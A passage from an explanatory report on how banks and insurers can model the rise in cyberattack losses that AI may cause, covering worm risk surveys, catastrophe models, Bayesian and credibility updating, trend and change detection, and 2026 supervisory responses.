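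Halstead and Righetti then suppose that AI lets 25% of the professional hackers develop an elite exploit with three months of full-time work. If nothing else in the table changes, the chance of an attack rises only from about 4% to 6%, because most of these hackers still couldn't complete the other steps. If AI also does all the other steps, the chance rises to about 25%. Halstead and Righetti think that an AI able to write such exploits would probably help with the rest too, so the larger figure may be closer to the truth. In their full simulation, the added damage is roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

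A weakness of the model is its assumption that everyone in a class is equally able. The 25% is therefore the chance that all professional hackers, of whom there may be 10,000 to 100,000, are able, and otherwise none are. If ten of them were willing and each had a separate 25% chance of being able, the chance that at least one was able would be 94%. Halstead and Righetti say that in retrospect they might have included the number of attackers as a separate factor.

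They also leave out worms that can change their own code after release, which might do similar damage without an elite exploit. In 2026, researchers demonstrated an adaptive worm in a laboratory.

### What past worms cost

Damage estimates for worms are mostly poor. At one congressional hearing in 2003, estimates for the SoBig worm ranged from $500 million to $30 billion. Halstead and Righetti found only one academic study of NotPetya that explained its method. It added up $1.8 billion in losses that eight companies reported, then compared those companies' customers with similar firms and found another $7.3 billion in lost revenue. The total is about $12 billion in 2026 dollars. It leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, although Ukraine had about three quarters of the infections. However, it also counts sales that rivals may have picked up. A rougher method that starts from a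 Ukrainian minister's estimate gives $2.6 billion. Halstead and Righetti settle on $1 billion to $4 billion for WannaCry.

WannaCry and NotPetya could both have been much worse. A researcher found a way to switch WannaCry off after seven hours, and NotPetya's makers had aimed it at Ukraine. Simple extrapolations to a worldwide attack give losses from $25 billion to several trillion dollars. The high figures are implausible because victims would disconnect their systems and because costs don't grow in proportion to infections. A company that has already shut down loses little more when the rest of its computers fail. Security has also improved since 2017, so Halstead and Righetti use $150 billion as a rough upper limit on losses from a worm today.

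### What the survey found

To check their own judgement, Halstead and Righetti surveyed cybersecurity experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting tournaments. They invited 33 people. Thirteen forecasters and eight experts responded in summer 2025, and 13 forecasters and four experts responded in a second round that winter. Participants didn't see the researchers' own estimates, which avoided anchoring, but they also couldn't discuss their answers as they would in a Delphi study.

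In the first round, survey participants estimated the chance of at least one worm causing $10 billion or more of damage in 2026, and the expected damage from all worms that year. They gave one set of estimates assuming no further AI progress, and another assuming that AI had given hackers the exploit ability and that anyone could download the model without safeguards.

| Median answer for 2026 | Experts, no further AI progress | Experts, with the exploit ability | Forecasters, no further AI progress | Forecasters, with the exploit ability |
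|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a worm costing $10bn or more | about 12% | 41% | about 5% | 15% |
| Expected damage from all worms | $15bn | $67bn | $10bn | $33bn |

The chance of a very large worm roughly tripled. Halstead and Righetti put the rise in expected damage at two- to fivefold.

The dollar figures are less reliable than the ratios. Two worms since 2009 have cost $1 billion or more, for a historical average of roughly $1 billion a year. Even the figures that assume no further AI progress are therefore more than ten times too high, and Halstead and Righetti call the dollar figures implausible. The same respondents' answers about $10 billion worms imply only $2.4 billion a year for the experts and $1 billion for the forecasters. Much of the gap probably comes from tiny probabilities of enormous losses. The median expert put the chance of damage between $1 trillion and $10 trillion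 at 0.095%. If the damage were $3 trillion, that chance alone would add almost $3 billion a year, and few people can say whether 0.095% is a better answer than 0.01%.

The ratios are steadier, with both groups giving increases of three to five times on both questions. An m of about 3 for large worms is therefore a reasonable summary of what these people believed, but there were very few of them. Halstead and Righetti chose experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report.

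The ratio also applies only if the condition is met. The median expert expected that in the early 2030s and the median forecaster around 2030. Halstead and Righetti now consider those dates conservative because Claude Mythos was far better at writing exploits than earlier models. They didn't think the condition had been met when they wrote, because nobody had released such a model without safeguards. But AISI has found that open-weight models trail the leading ones by four to seven months on cyber tasks. At that pace, an open-weight model matching the April 2026 version of Mythos would have been due between August and November 2026.

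Even then, the higher rate might not last all year. AI also helps software companies find and fix flaws, but users take time to install the fixes. Halstead and Righetti expect a new model to raise the risk for two weeks to three months, with an unclear effect after that. If the attack rate triples for three months and then returns to normal, the year's m is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × 1 = 1.5.

### Adding the worm to a bank's model

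To apply a scenario with a worldwide loss of $10 billion to a particular bank, the modeller needs the chance that the worm hits the bank and the bank's loss if it does. The eight companies in the NotPetya study lost an average of $225 million each, or about $300 million in 2026 money. Those are large firms that reported their losses, so the average is a guide to a bad case. Suppose any worm of this size has a 2% chance of hitting the bank.

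With the experts' 12% chance of a worm, the bank would suffer a $300 million loss about once in 420 years (0.12 × 0.02 = 0.0024). The modeller adds this to the simulation as a separate event type with its own frequency and severity. For the example firm with ten ordinary losses a year, the fitted lognormal alone predicts a single loss of $300 million about once in 3,200 years. Including the worm raises the frequency to about once in 370 years, or about once in 120 years with the experts' 41%.

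Including the worm raises the 99.9% quantile from $177 million to at least $300 million, even without any effect from AI. Tripling the chance of a worm then hardly moves the quantile, because the loss in this scenario has a fixed size. The probability of a year that bad does triple, so it is more informative here. Almost all of that probability comes from the 2% and 12% figures, and the firm can't confirm either from its own loss records.

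### Why an attack on the power grid is different

AI seems less likely to enable a disastrous attack on the power grid through a single improvement. GovAI's *Could AI Enable Catastrophic Cyberattacks on the US Power Grid?*, also from July 2026, estimates that causing $100 billion of damage would take a blackout affecting about 100 million people for roughly a week. That is about 10,000 times the disruption caused by any past cyberattack on a grid.

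This scenario has no equivalent of the elite exploit. The attackers would have to coordinate many different skills against dozens to hundreds of targets, so speeding up any one step would add little, as in Amdahl's law. A criminal group with AI good enough to do all of it could probably cause worse harm elsewhere. The most capable states may already be able to carry out such an attack, but fear of retaliation seems to deter them outside wartime. The report concludes that a $100 billion grid attack is a poor trigger for special safeguards, but that attacks causing $10 billion in damage look qualitatively easier and may be a more useful threshold.

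A worm scenario therefore needs an m that can jump when AI passes one test, whereas a grid scenario probably needs one that rises slowly. The severity of a grid attack is no better known than its frequency. Insurance Journal's *Business Blackout* describes an older Lloyd's scenario in which a cyberattack leaves 93 million people in 15 states and Washington, DC without power. The economic loss is as much as $1 trillion, and insurance claims could exceed $70 billion. GovAI's figures come to about $1,000 per person affected, compared with almost $11,000 at the top of the Lloyd's range.

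### How insurers model catastrophes

Insurers need many scenarios to estimate the distribution of losses across all their customers. For hurricanes and earthquakes, they use catastrophe models from specialist firms such as Verisk and Moody's RMS. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), cyber insurers increasingly do something similar by mapping which systems their customers share and simulating failures of those systems.

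A catastrophe model has three parts. Frequency is a list of possible events, each with an annual rate. The footprint is the set of customers that each event would hit, which for a hurricane depends on location and for a cyberattack on things like shared software or a shared cloud provider. Severity is what each affected customer would lose, after deductibles and policy limits. Adding up the customers' losses gives a total Lₑ for each event e, and the rate of events costing more than x is

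rate(L > x) = Σ νₑ × P(Lₑ > x)

where νₑ is the annual rate of event e. A common benchmark, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), is the 1-in-250-year loss, or the 99.6th percentile.

Suppose an insurer's model contains just three events:

| Event | Annual rate | Insurer's loss |
|---|---|---|
| Attack through a flaw in popular software | 0.05 | $30m |
| Attack that disables a cloud provider | 0.02 | $80m |
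| Destructive worm | 0.003 | $400m |

A 1-in-250-year loss has an annual rate of 0.004. The worm's rate is only 0.003, so the benchmark loss is $80 million. If AI triples the rate of worms, as the GovAI survey suggests it might, the worm's rate becomes 0.009 and the benchmark loss rises to $400 million. The average annual loss rises much less, from $4.3 million to $6.7 million. An event slightly too rare to set the benchmark can therefore have little effect on capital until its rate rises modestly.

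All three parts are less certain for cyberattacks than for storms. A Lloyd's worm scenario, which Halstead and Righetti use to check their damage estimates, specifies both a footprint and a severity. In its mildest version, the worm infects 1% to 9% of companies, depending on the industry, and about 15% of the computers at a typical infected company. The damage consists of clean-up costs of $350 per computer plus lost revenue, and totals between $85 billion and $193 billion. But Lloyd's gives no rate for the scenario, describing it only as unlikely but plausible. *Simplifying Cyber Cat(astrophe)s with Cyber Kittens* notes that the industry has no consensus on how to model such events. Insurers also pass on an unusually high share of their cyber risk to reinsurers, the companies that insure insurers, because they are uncomfortable keeping it.

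### One event or a hundred

The modelling firm CyberCube argued in 2026 that AI turns cyber from a frequency problem into an accumulation problem. Consider an insurer that pays $100,000 on every claim and expects 100 claims a year. The claims could come from separate attacks or from a single attack that hits many customers:

| Pattern of attacks | Average annual cost | Standard deviation | 1-in-250-year cost |
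|---|---|---|---|
| 100 separate attacks a year, one customer each | $10m | $1m | about $13m |
| One attack a year, 100 customers each | $10m | $10m | $40m |
| One attack every ten years, 1,000 customers each | $10m | $32m | $200m |

The average is the same in every row because it depends only on the expected number of claims. The standard deviation grows with the square root of the number of customers that one attack hits. In the second row the insurer has no claims in more than a third of years, and in the third row it has none in about nine years out of ten, so its recent claims record would make the business look very safe.

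A small shift from independent claims to shared events can greatly raise the cost of an extreme year. The insurer in the earlier example expects 300 claims a year from 20,000 policies, at €150,000 each. If the claims are independent, its 1-in-250-year cost is about €52 million. If a tenth of the claims come instead from an event that strikes on average once in ten years and hits 300 customers, the expected number of claims is still 300, so m is exactly 1. But the 1-in-250-year cost rises to about €128 million. Even a perfect measurement of m from average claim frequency would not detect this increase.

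AI could make very large losses more likely in several ways. Criminals who use the same few models may find the same flaws at about the same time. One operator with enough computing power could attack thousands of firms in a week. If AI agents tailor each attack to its victim, those firms might have no software in common, so a map of shared systems wouldn't reveal the danger. Businesses are also starting to depend on the same AI agents for their own work, and *Underwriting the Agent Economy* warns that a failure in one could cause losses at many firms at once.

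The wave of ransomware that began in 2020 caused the highest losses that cyber insurers had yet seen, but these were mild compared with the losses they feared could threaten the industry's survival. Insurers responded by demanding better security, turning customers away and raising prices. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* concludes from the historical record that insurers have priced catastrophic cyber risk fairly well. But the ransomware wave mainly made claims more frequent, which gave insurers time to adjust. Most of the losses from a worm would arrive before insurers could change their prices and terms at the next renewal. The record also contains so few catastrophes that prices could be much too low without anyone being able to tell.

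Selling more policies does not diversify away a loss that hits many policyholders at once. *Index insurance under demand and solvency constraints* (2025) argues that it may be impossible to map clearly how cyber policyholders are linked. It suggests a simpler model that adds one heavy-tailed loss to the ordinary claims, with a scale proportional to the number of policyholders. The shared loss per policyholder then stays the same as the insurer grows. The insurer therefore needs more policyholders to pool its risk safely than it would without the shared loss, and enough premium or reinsurance to cover a total shared loss that grows with its portfolio.

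## Combining the evidence while the threat changes

Trials, expert estimates and incident counts give different values of m. The trial with penetration testers gave about 2.3 if 40% of attackers use AI. Simulated expert estimates for one kind of ransomware ranged from 1.4 to 3.5, depending on the AI and how widely it was adopted. Incident responders' figures for October 2026 suggest a rise of about 40% in a year. A loss model needs one distribution for m and a way to revise it as losses come in.

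Banks faced the same problem under Basel II, which required them to use several kinds of evidence without telling them how to combine it. *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory* (Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich, 2007) describes a common shortcut in which a bank estimated one attack rate from its own losses and another from industry data, then averaged them with a weight that an expert chose. This procedure has no way to determine the right weight, but Bayesian statistics can supply one.

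### Updating m after a year of losses

A Bayesian modeller starts with a prior, a probability distribution for m that reflects the evidence from before the new data. For an attack rate, the convenient choice is a gamma distribution, which covers only positive values. It has two parameters, a shape and a rate, and its mean is the shape divided by the rate. A gamma with shape 7 and rate 5 has a mean of 1.4, the value from the worked trial example, and puts 90% of its probability between 0.66 and 2.4. Under this prior, there is a 24% chance that m is below 1, which could happen if defenders gain more from AI than attackers do.

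Suppose the example firm, which expects ten losses a year without AI, then has a year with 20. The prior is proportional to m⁶e^(−5m), and the chance of 20 losses at a given m is proportional to m²⁰e^(−10m). Multiplying them gives

m²⁶ × e^(−15m)

which is a gamma distribution with shape 27 and rate 15. To update the distribution, the modeller adds the observed losses to the shape and the expected losses to the rate. The mean of m rises from 1.4 to 27/15 = 1.8, and the chance that m is below 1 falls to about 0.3%.

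The calculation treats the baseline of ten losses as known. If the true baseline was 12, part of the rise in m corrects that error. If criminals changed their methods for reasons unrelated to AI, m includes the effect of those changes too. This hardly affects next year's loss forecast, but it makes 1.8 an unreliable estimate of the effect of AI.

### How much weight the new losses get

The observed losses alone would put m at 20/10, or 2.0. The updated mean is a weighted average of that figure and the prior mean:

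(2/3) × 2.0 + (1/3) × 1.4 = 1.8

Actuaries calculate such weights with credibility theory. In the Bühlmann-Straub model, the version that Bühlmann and colleagues use, the weight on a firm's own data is

w / (w + σ²/τ²)

Here w is the amount of data (10 expected losses), σ² is the chance variance of the observed ratio for one unit of data, and τ² is the variance of m in the prior. For Poisson counts, σ² equals the prior mean, 1.4. The prior's variance is 7/25, or 0.28, so σ²/τ² is 5 and the weight is 10/15. The prior therefore counts as much as half a year of the firm's loss data.

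The modeller chooses the strength of the prior, and the data change the estimate less when the prior is stronger. With a gamma of shape 28 and rate 20, which has the same mean, the year with 20 losses raises m only to 1.6. Clustering also reduces the weight on the data. If the variance of the count is three times that of a Poisson count, σ² is 4.2, the weight drops to 0.4, and the estimate of m is 1.64.

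Credibility weights also work for the tail of the severity distribution, which has more influence on the 99.9% quantile. In a numerical example, Bühlmann and colleagues take a bank with ten categories of loss and ten losses above $1 million in each. They give each category's estimate of the tail exponent a weight of 0.45 and the bank-wide estimate a weight of 0.55. Few banks have had ten losses that large from attacks, and even with ten, more than half the weight in this example is on the bank-wide estimate.

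### Adding expert opinion

Lambrigger, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *The Quantification of Operational Risk using Internal Data, Relevant External Data*, extended the method to three sources. Industry data supply the prior, the bank's counts update it, and experts' opinions update it again. They assume that each expert's estimate is right on average and has a typical error of 1/√ξ of the true value, where ξ (xi) is larger for more reliable experts. Applied to m with J experts, their result is a distribution proportional to

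m^ν × e^(−ωm − φ/m)

where

- ν = prior shape − 1 − Jξ + observed losses
- ω = prior rate + expected losses
- φ = Jξ × the experts' average estimate

Suppose three experts estimate m at 2, 3 and 4. Lambrigger and colleagues estimate ξ by squaring the ratio of the experts' mean to their standard deviation, here (3/1)² = 9. With the earlier prior and the year of 20 losses, ν is −1, ω is 15 and φ is 81. Including the experts' estimates raises the mean of m from 1.8 to about 2.3.

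That is too much if the three formed their views from the same news reports. Counting them as one expert who said 3 gives a mean of 2.1. The formula also assumes that the experts' views are independent of the bank's loss record, but experts who have followed this autumn's surge in incidents have probably seen some of the attacks in that record.

Expert bias is harder to correct. Lambrigger and colleagues note that only a regulator, who sees the whole market, might be able to recognise it. Nobody has such a view of AI uplift. Murray and colleagues' human and simulated experts disagreed widely, and without a record of outcomes we can't tell which were closer. A cautious modeller can lower ξ and check how far the final quantile moves when one expert is left out.

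A Bayesian network like the one Jackson and colleagues propose could produce the prior for m, and the gamma update could then revise that prior using loss data.

### From an uncertain m to a loss distribution

To carry the uncertainty about m into the annual loss distribution, the modeller adds one step to the usual simulation. For each simulated year, the modeller first draws m from the gamma distribution with shape 27 and rate 15, then draws the number of losses from a Poisson distribution with mean 10m.

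Next year's count has a mean of 18 and a variance of 30. A Poisson count with the same mean would have a variance of 18, and the extra 12 comes from uncertainty about m. The probability of 30 or more losses is about 3%, compared with 0.6% for the Poisson.

| | Before the year with 20 losses | After it |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of m | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 90% range for m | 0.66 to 2.4 | 1.3 to 2.4 |
| Expected losses next year | 14 | 18 |
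| Variance of next year's count | 42 | 30 |
| Average annual loss | $10.3m | $13.3m |
| 99.9% quantile | $211m | $241m |
| The same, at the two ends of the range for m | $142m to $278m | $201m to $279m |

The quantiles use the refined single-loss approximation with the firm's lognormal severities. The additional variance adds only about $0.5 million to the $241 million, as expected for a firm with heavy-tailed losses.

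For the last row, the modeller fixes m, simulates many years with it, records the quantile, and starts again with another m. This takes much more computation, but it separates the cost of a terrible year ($241 million) from the uncertainty about that cost ($201 million to $279 million). The year with 20 losses mainly raised the bottom of that range, because it made small values of m implausible.

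### When the rate does not stand still

The gamma update assumes that m stays the same from year to year, but Jackson and colleagues describe how much changed within 2025. Early that year, a criminal with limited skills used an AI coding agent to extort 17 organisations in a month. By November, Anthropic had reported an espionage campaign in which AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work.

Long averages react slowly when the frequency of losses changes. If a firm has ten losses a year for nine years and 20 in the tenth, its ten-year average rises only 10%, to 11, although annual losses have doubled. The average needs nine more years at the new rate to reach 20. The ten-year loss history in the Basel capital formula has the same lag.

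The plain Bayesian update has the same weakness. In Lambrigger and colleagues' yearly rule, each year adds to ω and nothing reduces it, so each new year counts for less than the one before. Starting from its prior, the example firm has a gamma with shape 57 and rate 55 after five years of ten losses each. A sixth year with 20 losses then raises the mean of m only from 1.04 to 1.18.

A simple remedy is to discount old data. Before each update, the modeller multiplies the shape and the rate by a factor d below 1, so that a loss from k years ago counts as dᵏ of a loss. The mean stays where it was, but the distribution widens, and the new year gets more weight. The table shows the average estimate after a firm's attack rate jumps from 10 to 20, and the typical error that chance causes while the rate is steady at 10:

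| Method | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 5 years | Typical error at a steady rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-year average | 11 | 12 | 13 | 15 | 1.0 |
| Discounting, d = 0.8 | 12 | 13.6 | 14.9 | 16.7 | 1.05 |
| Discounting, d = 0.5 | 15 | 17.5 | 18.8 | 19.7 | 1.8 |
| Last year only | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 3.2 |

Discounting at 0.8 is about as stable as the ten-year average and adapts faster for the first several years, so there is little reason to prefer the flat average. Below 0.8, the estimate adapts faster still but becomes noisier. Discounting cannot predict a rise at any value of d, because it only changes how quickly the estimate follows losses that have already happened.

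### A trend tied to AI ability

To get ahead of the losses, a modeller can link the attack rate to something that moves earlier, such as test results for AI models:

λ(t) = λ₀ × e^(β × c(t))

Here c(t) is the number of times AI's hacking ability has doubled since a base date, and β is the effect of one doubling on the logarithm of the attack rate. The most useful published measure of c is AISI's estimate that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete doubled every 4.7 months in the period to February 2026. At that pace, ability doubles about 2.6 times a year. Models released since then have exceeded this trend.

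If the median increase of 41% that responders reported for October 2026 came entirely from AI, and losses grew in line with incidents, each doubling would raise the attack rate by about 14%. If the doubling time then shortened to three months, the model would predict growth of 71% a year instead of 41%, before any of the extra losses had occurred.

The pace of testing and the pace of insurance are badly matched:

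| Cycle | Length | Growth in AI task length over one cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly risk review | 3 months | 1.6 times |
| Cyber policy, from one renewal to the next | 12 months | 5.9 times |
| Average gap between claims from 2025 and losses on policies sold in 2027 | 30 months | more than 80 times |

An insurer that prices 2027 policies from 2025 claims is therefore extrapolating across more than six doublings. The correction factor is about 2.4 if β is 14% per doubling, 1.8 if it is 10%, and 3.2 if it is 20%.

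Nobody can estimate β well, because AI ability has risen steadily throughout the period with data, and so have other things, including extortion without encryption and victims' willingness to report. A regression on a few years of claims can't separate their effects. The effect of a doubling may also change. It could shrink once attacks are limited by how fast criminals can launder money, or jump when AI first writes the kind of exploit that a worm needs. A constant delay before criminals get new models is less of a problem, because it shifts the whole curve later without changing its growth rate.

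### Detecting a jump

An insurer or bank can also monitor its losses and revise the model when the evidence of a change is strong enough. One standard method, CUSUM (cumulative sum), compares two rates, such as 10 and 14 losses a year. For each new period, the analyst calculates how much more likely the count is at the higher rate. A year with 14 losses is only about twice as likely at a rate of 14 as at a rate of 10. The analyst adds up the logarithms of these ratios and raises an alarm when the total crosses a threshold. Whenever the total falls below zero, the analyst resets it to zero so that calm years don't mask a recent rise.

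With a threshold of 20 to 1, the example firm would need about four years on average to detect a rise of 40%, and about nine months to detect a doubling. An insurer that expects 300 claims a year would detect the 40% rise in about seven weeks, or about five months if clustering triples the variance of its counts. Late reporting lengthens these times. A lower threshold gives faster alarms but more false ones. A single bank can therefore use change detection only for very large jumps, and needs other firms' data to catch a 40% rise.

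### Attacks that come in waves

A rise in the count can also be a wave that will pass. Hawkes processes, which seismologists use for aftershocks, describe events that make further events more likely for a while:

λ(t) = μ + Σ αe^(−b(t − tᵢ)), over all earlier attacks tᵢ

The background rate is μ, each attack raises the rate by α, and the increase fades at speed b. Each attack directly triggers n = α/b others on average. If n is below 1, the long-run rate is μ/(1 − n). If waves are also short compared with a year, the variance of the yearly count is about 1/(1 − n)² times its mean.

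If a firm faces five background attacks a year and each attack triggers an average of n = 0.5 further attacks, it has ten attacks a year with a variance of about 40. If AI raises n to 0.6, for example because criminals copy each other's methods faster, the mean rises by 25% to 12.5 and the variance nearly doubles to about 78. Applying a multiplier to a Poisson count would capture the rise in the mean but miss the near doubling of the variance. The mechanism is plausible. Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026) reports that three British authorities think AI is shortening the gap between the discovery of a flaw and attacks on it.

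*Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance* (Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet, 2021) tested related models on the Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's public list of American data breaches. It found that breaches triggered one another, within and across types of breach and victim. The models fitted better when the effect of a breach built up before fading than when it was strongest immediately, as in the formula above. The list mostly records when breaches became public, so some of the apparent clustering may come from the timing of announcements. A flaw in shared software can also cause a burst of attacks that looks like contagion even though no attack triggered another.

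The same list of breaches has led researchers to opposite conclusions about whether breaches are becoming more frequent. *Hype and Heavy Tails* (Edwards, Hofmeyr and Forrest, 2016) found that breaches had become neither more frequent nor larger over a decade. *Modeling and Predicting Cyber Hacking Breaches* (Xu, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2018) looked only at hacking and found that incidents had become more frequent but not larger. Since the choice of which breaches to count can change the answer even with ten years of data, a trend estimated from a few quarters of 2026 claims should have a wide margin of error. Both studies also predate AI that could carry out attacks by itself.

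### Defenders and displaced attackers

The value of m that a firm experiences depends on how quickly defenders respond as well as on what attackers do, but every method so far considers only the attackers. Suppose that each new AI model initially adds ten losses a year to a firm's usual ten, and that defenders halve the excess every three months. If one model comes out each year, the average m is about 1.4. If one comes out every six months, it is 1.7, and if defenders also take six months to halve the excess, it is 2.4. A modeller who knew only the size of the initial jump would enter 2 in all three cases.

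The evidence is mixed on how quickly defenders respond. The fall in Chubb's American claims after 2020, which the insurer credits to better security, suggests that they can respond quickly. But the European Central Bank, which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found weaknesses in cyber and IT risk management at 92% of lenders in its latest review, and nearly three quarters received poor scores (Walker, 2026, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks*). Britain's Financial Conduct Authority has also warned that firms' existing controls cannot keep up (Hodge, 2026, *FCA warns AI may reveal more cyber vulnerabilities firms can cope with*).

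The ECB also thinks attackers may now have an advantage. In the ECB article *Decoding the cyber-AI nexus*, Wendelborn (2026) attributes this possible advantage to attacks getting cheaper and faster while protection costs more. According to EconoTimes' *ECB says AI could give cyberattackers an advantage over banks* (2026), the ECB considers even banks with strong security at risk because access to the most advanced models is unequal and banks depend on outside providers. A bank can't fix a flaw in a supplier's software until the supplier issues a patch, so part of its response time is outside its control.

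Attackers can also move to easier targets. For example, 100 banks might each have ten losses a year from 10,000 attempts, until half of them improve their controls enough to halve the chance that an attempt succeeds. If attackers carry on as before, the improved banks have five losses each, and the average across all the banks falls by 25%. If attackers instead divide the same total number of attempts in proportion to the chance of success at each bank, the improved banks have 3.3 losses each and the others 13.3, so the average falls by 17%.

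A bank that did nothing would thus see its attack rate rise by a third even without AI. If AI then multiplied every bank's losses by 1.4, the improved banks would have 4.7 losses, still fewer than they started with, and the others would have 18.7. An industry-wide m can therefore be wrong for every individual bank. An insurer that covers banks of both kinds can use the average as long as its customers resemble the market, which they don't if better-protected banks buy less insurance.

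### Testing the forecasts

A single firm has almost no way to test its estimate of the 99.9% quantile. If the estimate is correct, the firm's losses have a 1% chance of exceeding it at some point in ten years, and if the true risk is twice as high, the chance is 2%. Frequency forecasts are easier to test because losses of any size are more common than losses above that quantile.

Before each year starts, the modeller should write down the full predicted distribution of that year's count, along with the predictions of rival models, and afterwards compare the probabilities they gave the actual count. In the example firm's year with 20 losses, a model with no AI effect had given that count a probability of 0.19%, and the gamma prior had given it 3.2%, 17 times as much. Had the firm suffered ten losses, the model with no AI effect would have done better, with 12.5% against 6.4%. Adding up the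 logarithms of these probabilities over several years and many firms gives a fair score, since a model can't improve its total by always predicting a vague range.

Pooling data across banks makes a rise in loss frequency detectable much sooner. Shevchenko and Peters reproduce 2004 figures for 23 American banks, which together had about 7,200 external fraud losses a year. Even if clustering made the variance ten times the mean, that total would vary by only about 4% from year to year, so a rise of 15% would stand out. A consortium such as ORX could test for a rise every quarter if its members reported promptly.

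Banks could also test the parts of m separately, because volume uplift would appear in records of blocked attempts long before it appeared in losses. This works only if the bank keeps its definition of an attempt fixed while its monitoring improves, since better detection also finds more attempts.

A forecast can change the outcome used to test it. A bank that predicts an m of 2 may spend more on security and then see no increase, so its model may look wrong even if it was right about attackers. The remedy is to record the assumed state of the defences with each forecast, and to score the forecast only against firms whose defences stayed close to that state.

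### What supervisors asked for in 2026

On 7 July 2026, Claudia Buch, chair of the ECB's Supervisory Board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks that the ECB supervises. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), described a "long-term shift in the threat landscape", which supports modelling a trend rather than a temporary spike. Each bank had to submit an action plan by 31 October. The short-term measures were faster patching, better monitoring and detection, and checks on outside IT providers. Longer-term measures included replacing outdated systems and rehearsing recovery from fast, high-volume attacks.

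The letter mentions a "higher probability" of incidents but doesn't ask banks to estimate that probability or their losses. Its closest request is that banks review their risk appetite frameworks, the documents that set out how much risk they will accept, and update the metrics and tolerance thresholds. A bank could use that review to set a limit on its expected number of losses from attacks, which would require a value for m.

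The ECB's *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), dated 9 November, says that supervisors are assessing the plans and will share good practices. A comparison across banks could also help modellers if it shows which defences differ and by how much. Matching banks' patching speeds with their later losses would give direct evidence of how defence changes p, the chance that an attack succeeds.

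The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), which monitors risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, issued a warning on the same day as Buch's letter. Its *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective* (2026) lists the "collapse of defensive time buffers" and common exposures among its concerns. The ESRB plans to reassess the threat every quarter, which suits the speed of AI progress much better than annual loss data does. The EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and markets (ESAs) set out possible protective measures under existing rules in their *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026).

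In November, the Bank of England, its Prudential Regulation Authority and the FCA proposed guidance on preparing for cyberattacks and recovering from them (Investment Week, *UK regulators set cyberattack expectations as incidents rise*, 2026). The guidance would place responsibility at board level (Shepherd, *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience*, 2026). The authorities' advice on AI and patching is separate from that consultation and not binding. The Bank of England will also include advanced AI in its 2027 operational resilience stress test, and is preparing an exercise on how authorities would coordinate during simultaneous incidents (Business Quarter, *Bank plans frontier AI stress test*, 2026). The stress test examines how well firms cope once an attack has happened, so its results can inform estimates of severity and of the chance that several firms fail together,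 but not of how often attacks will occur.

*European regulators warned financial firms face AI cyber crisis* (Clancy, 2026) reported on 3 December that authorities were under pressure to produce "quick and dirty" solutions and to act on poor patching by large technology companies. Meanwhile, the ECB has moved the deadline for its annual IT risk questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027 so that banks can concentrate on their action plans. This delays one of the ECB's regular sources of data on banks' defences by five months, about as long as AI's hacking ability takes to double.
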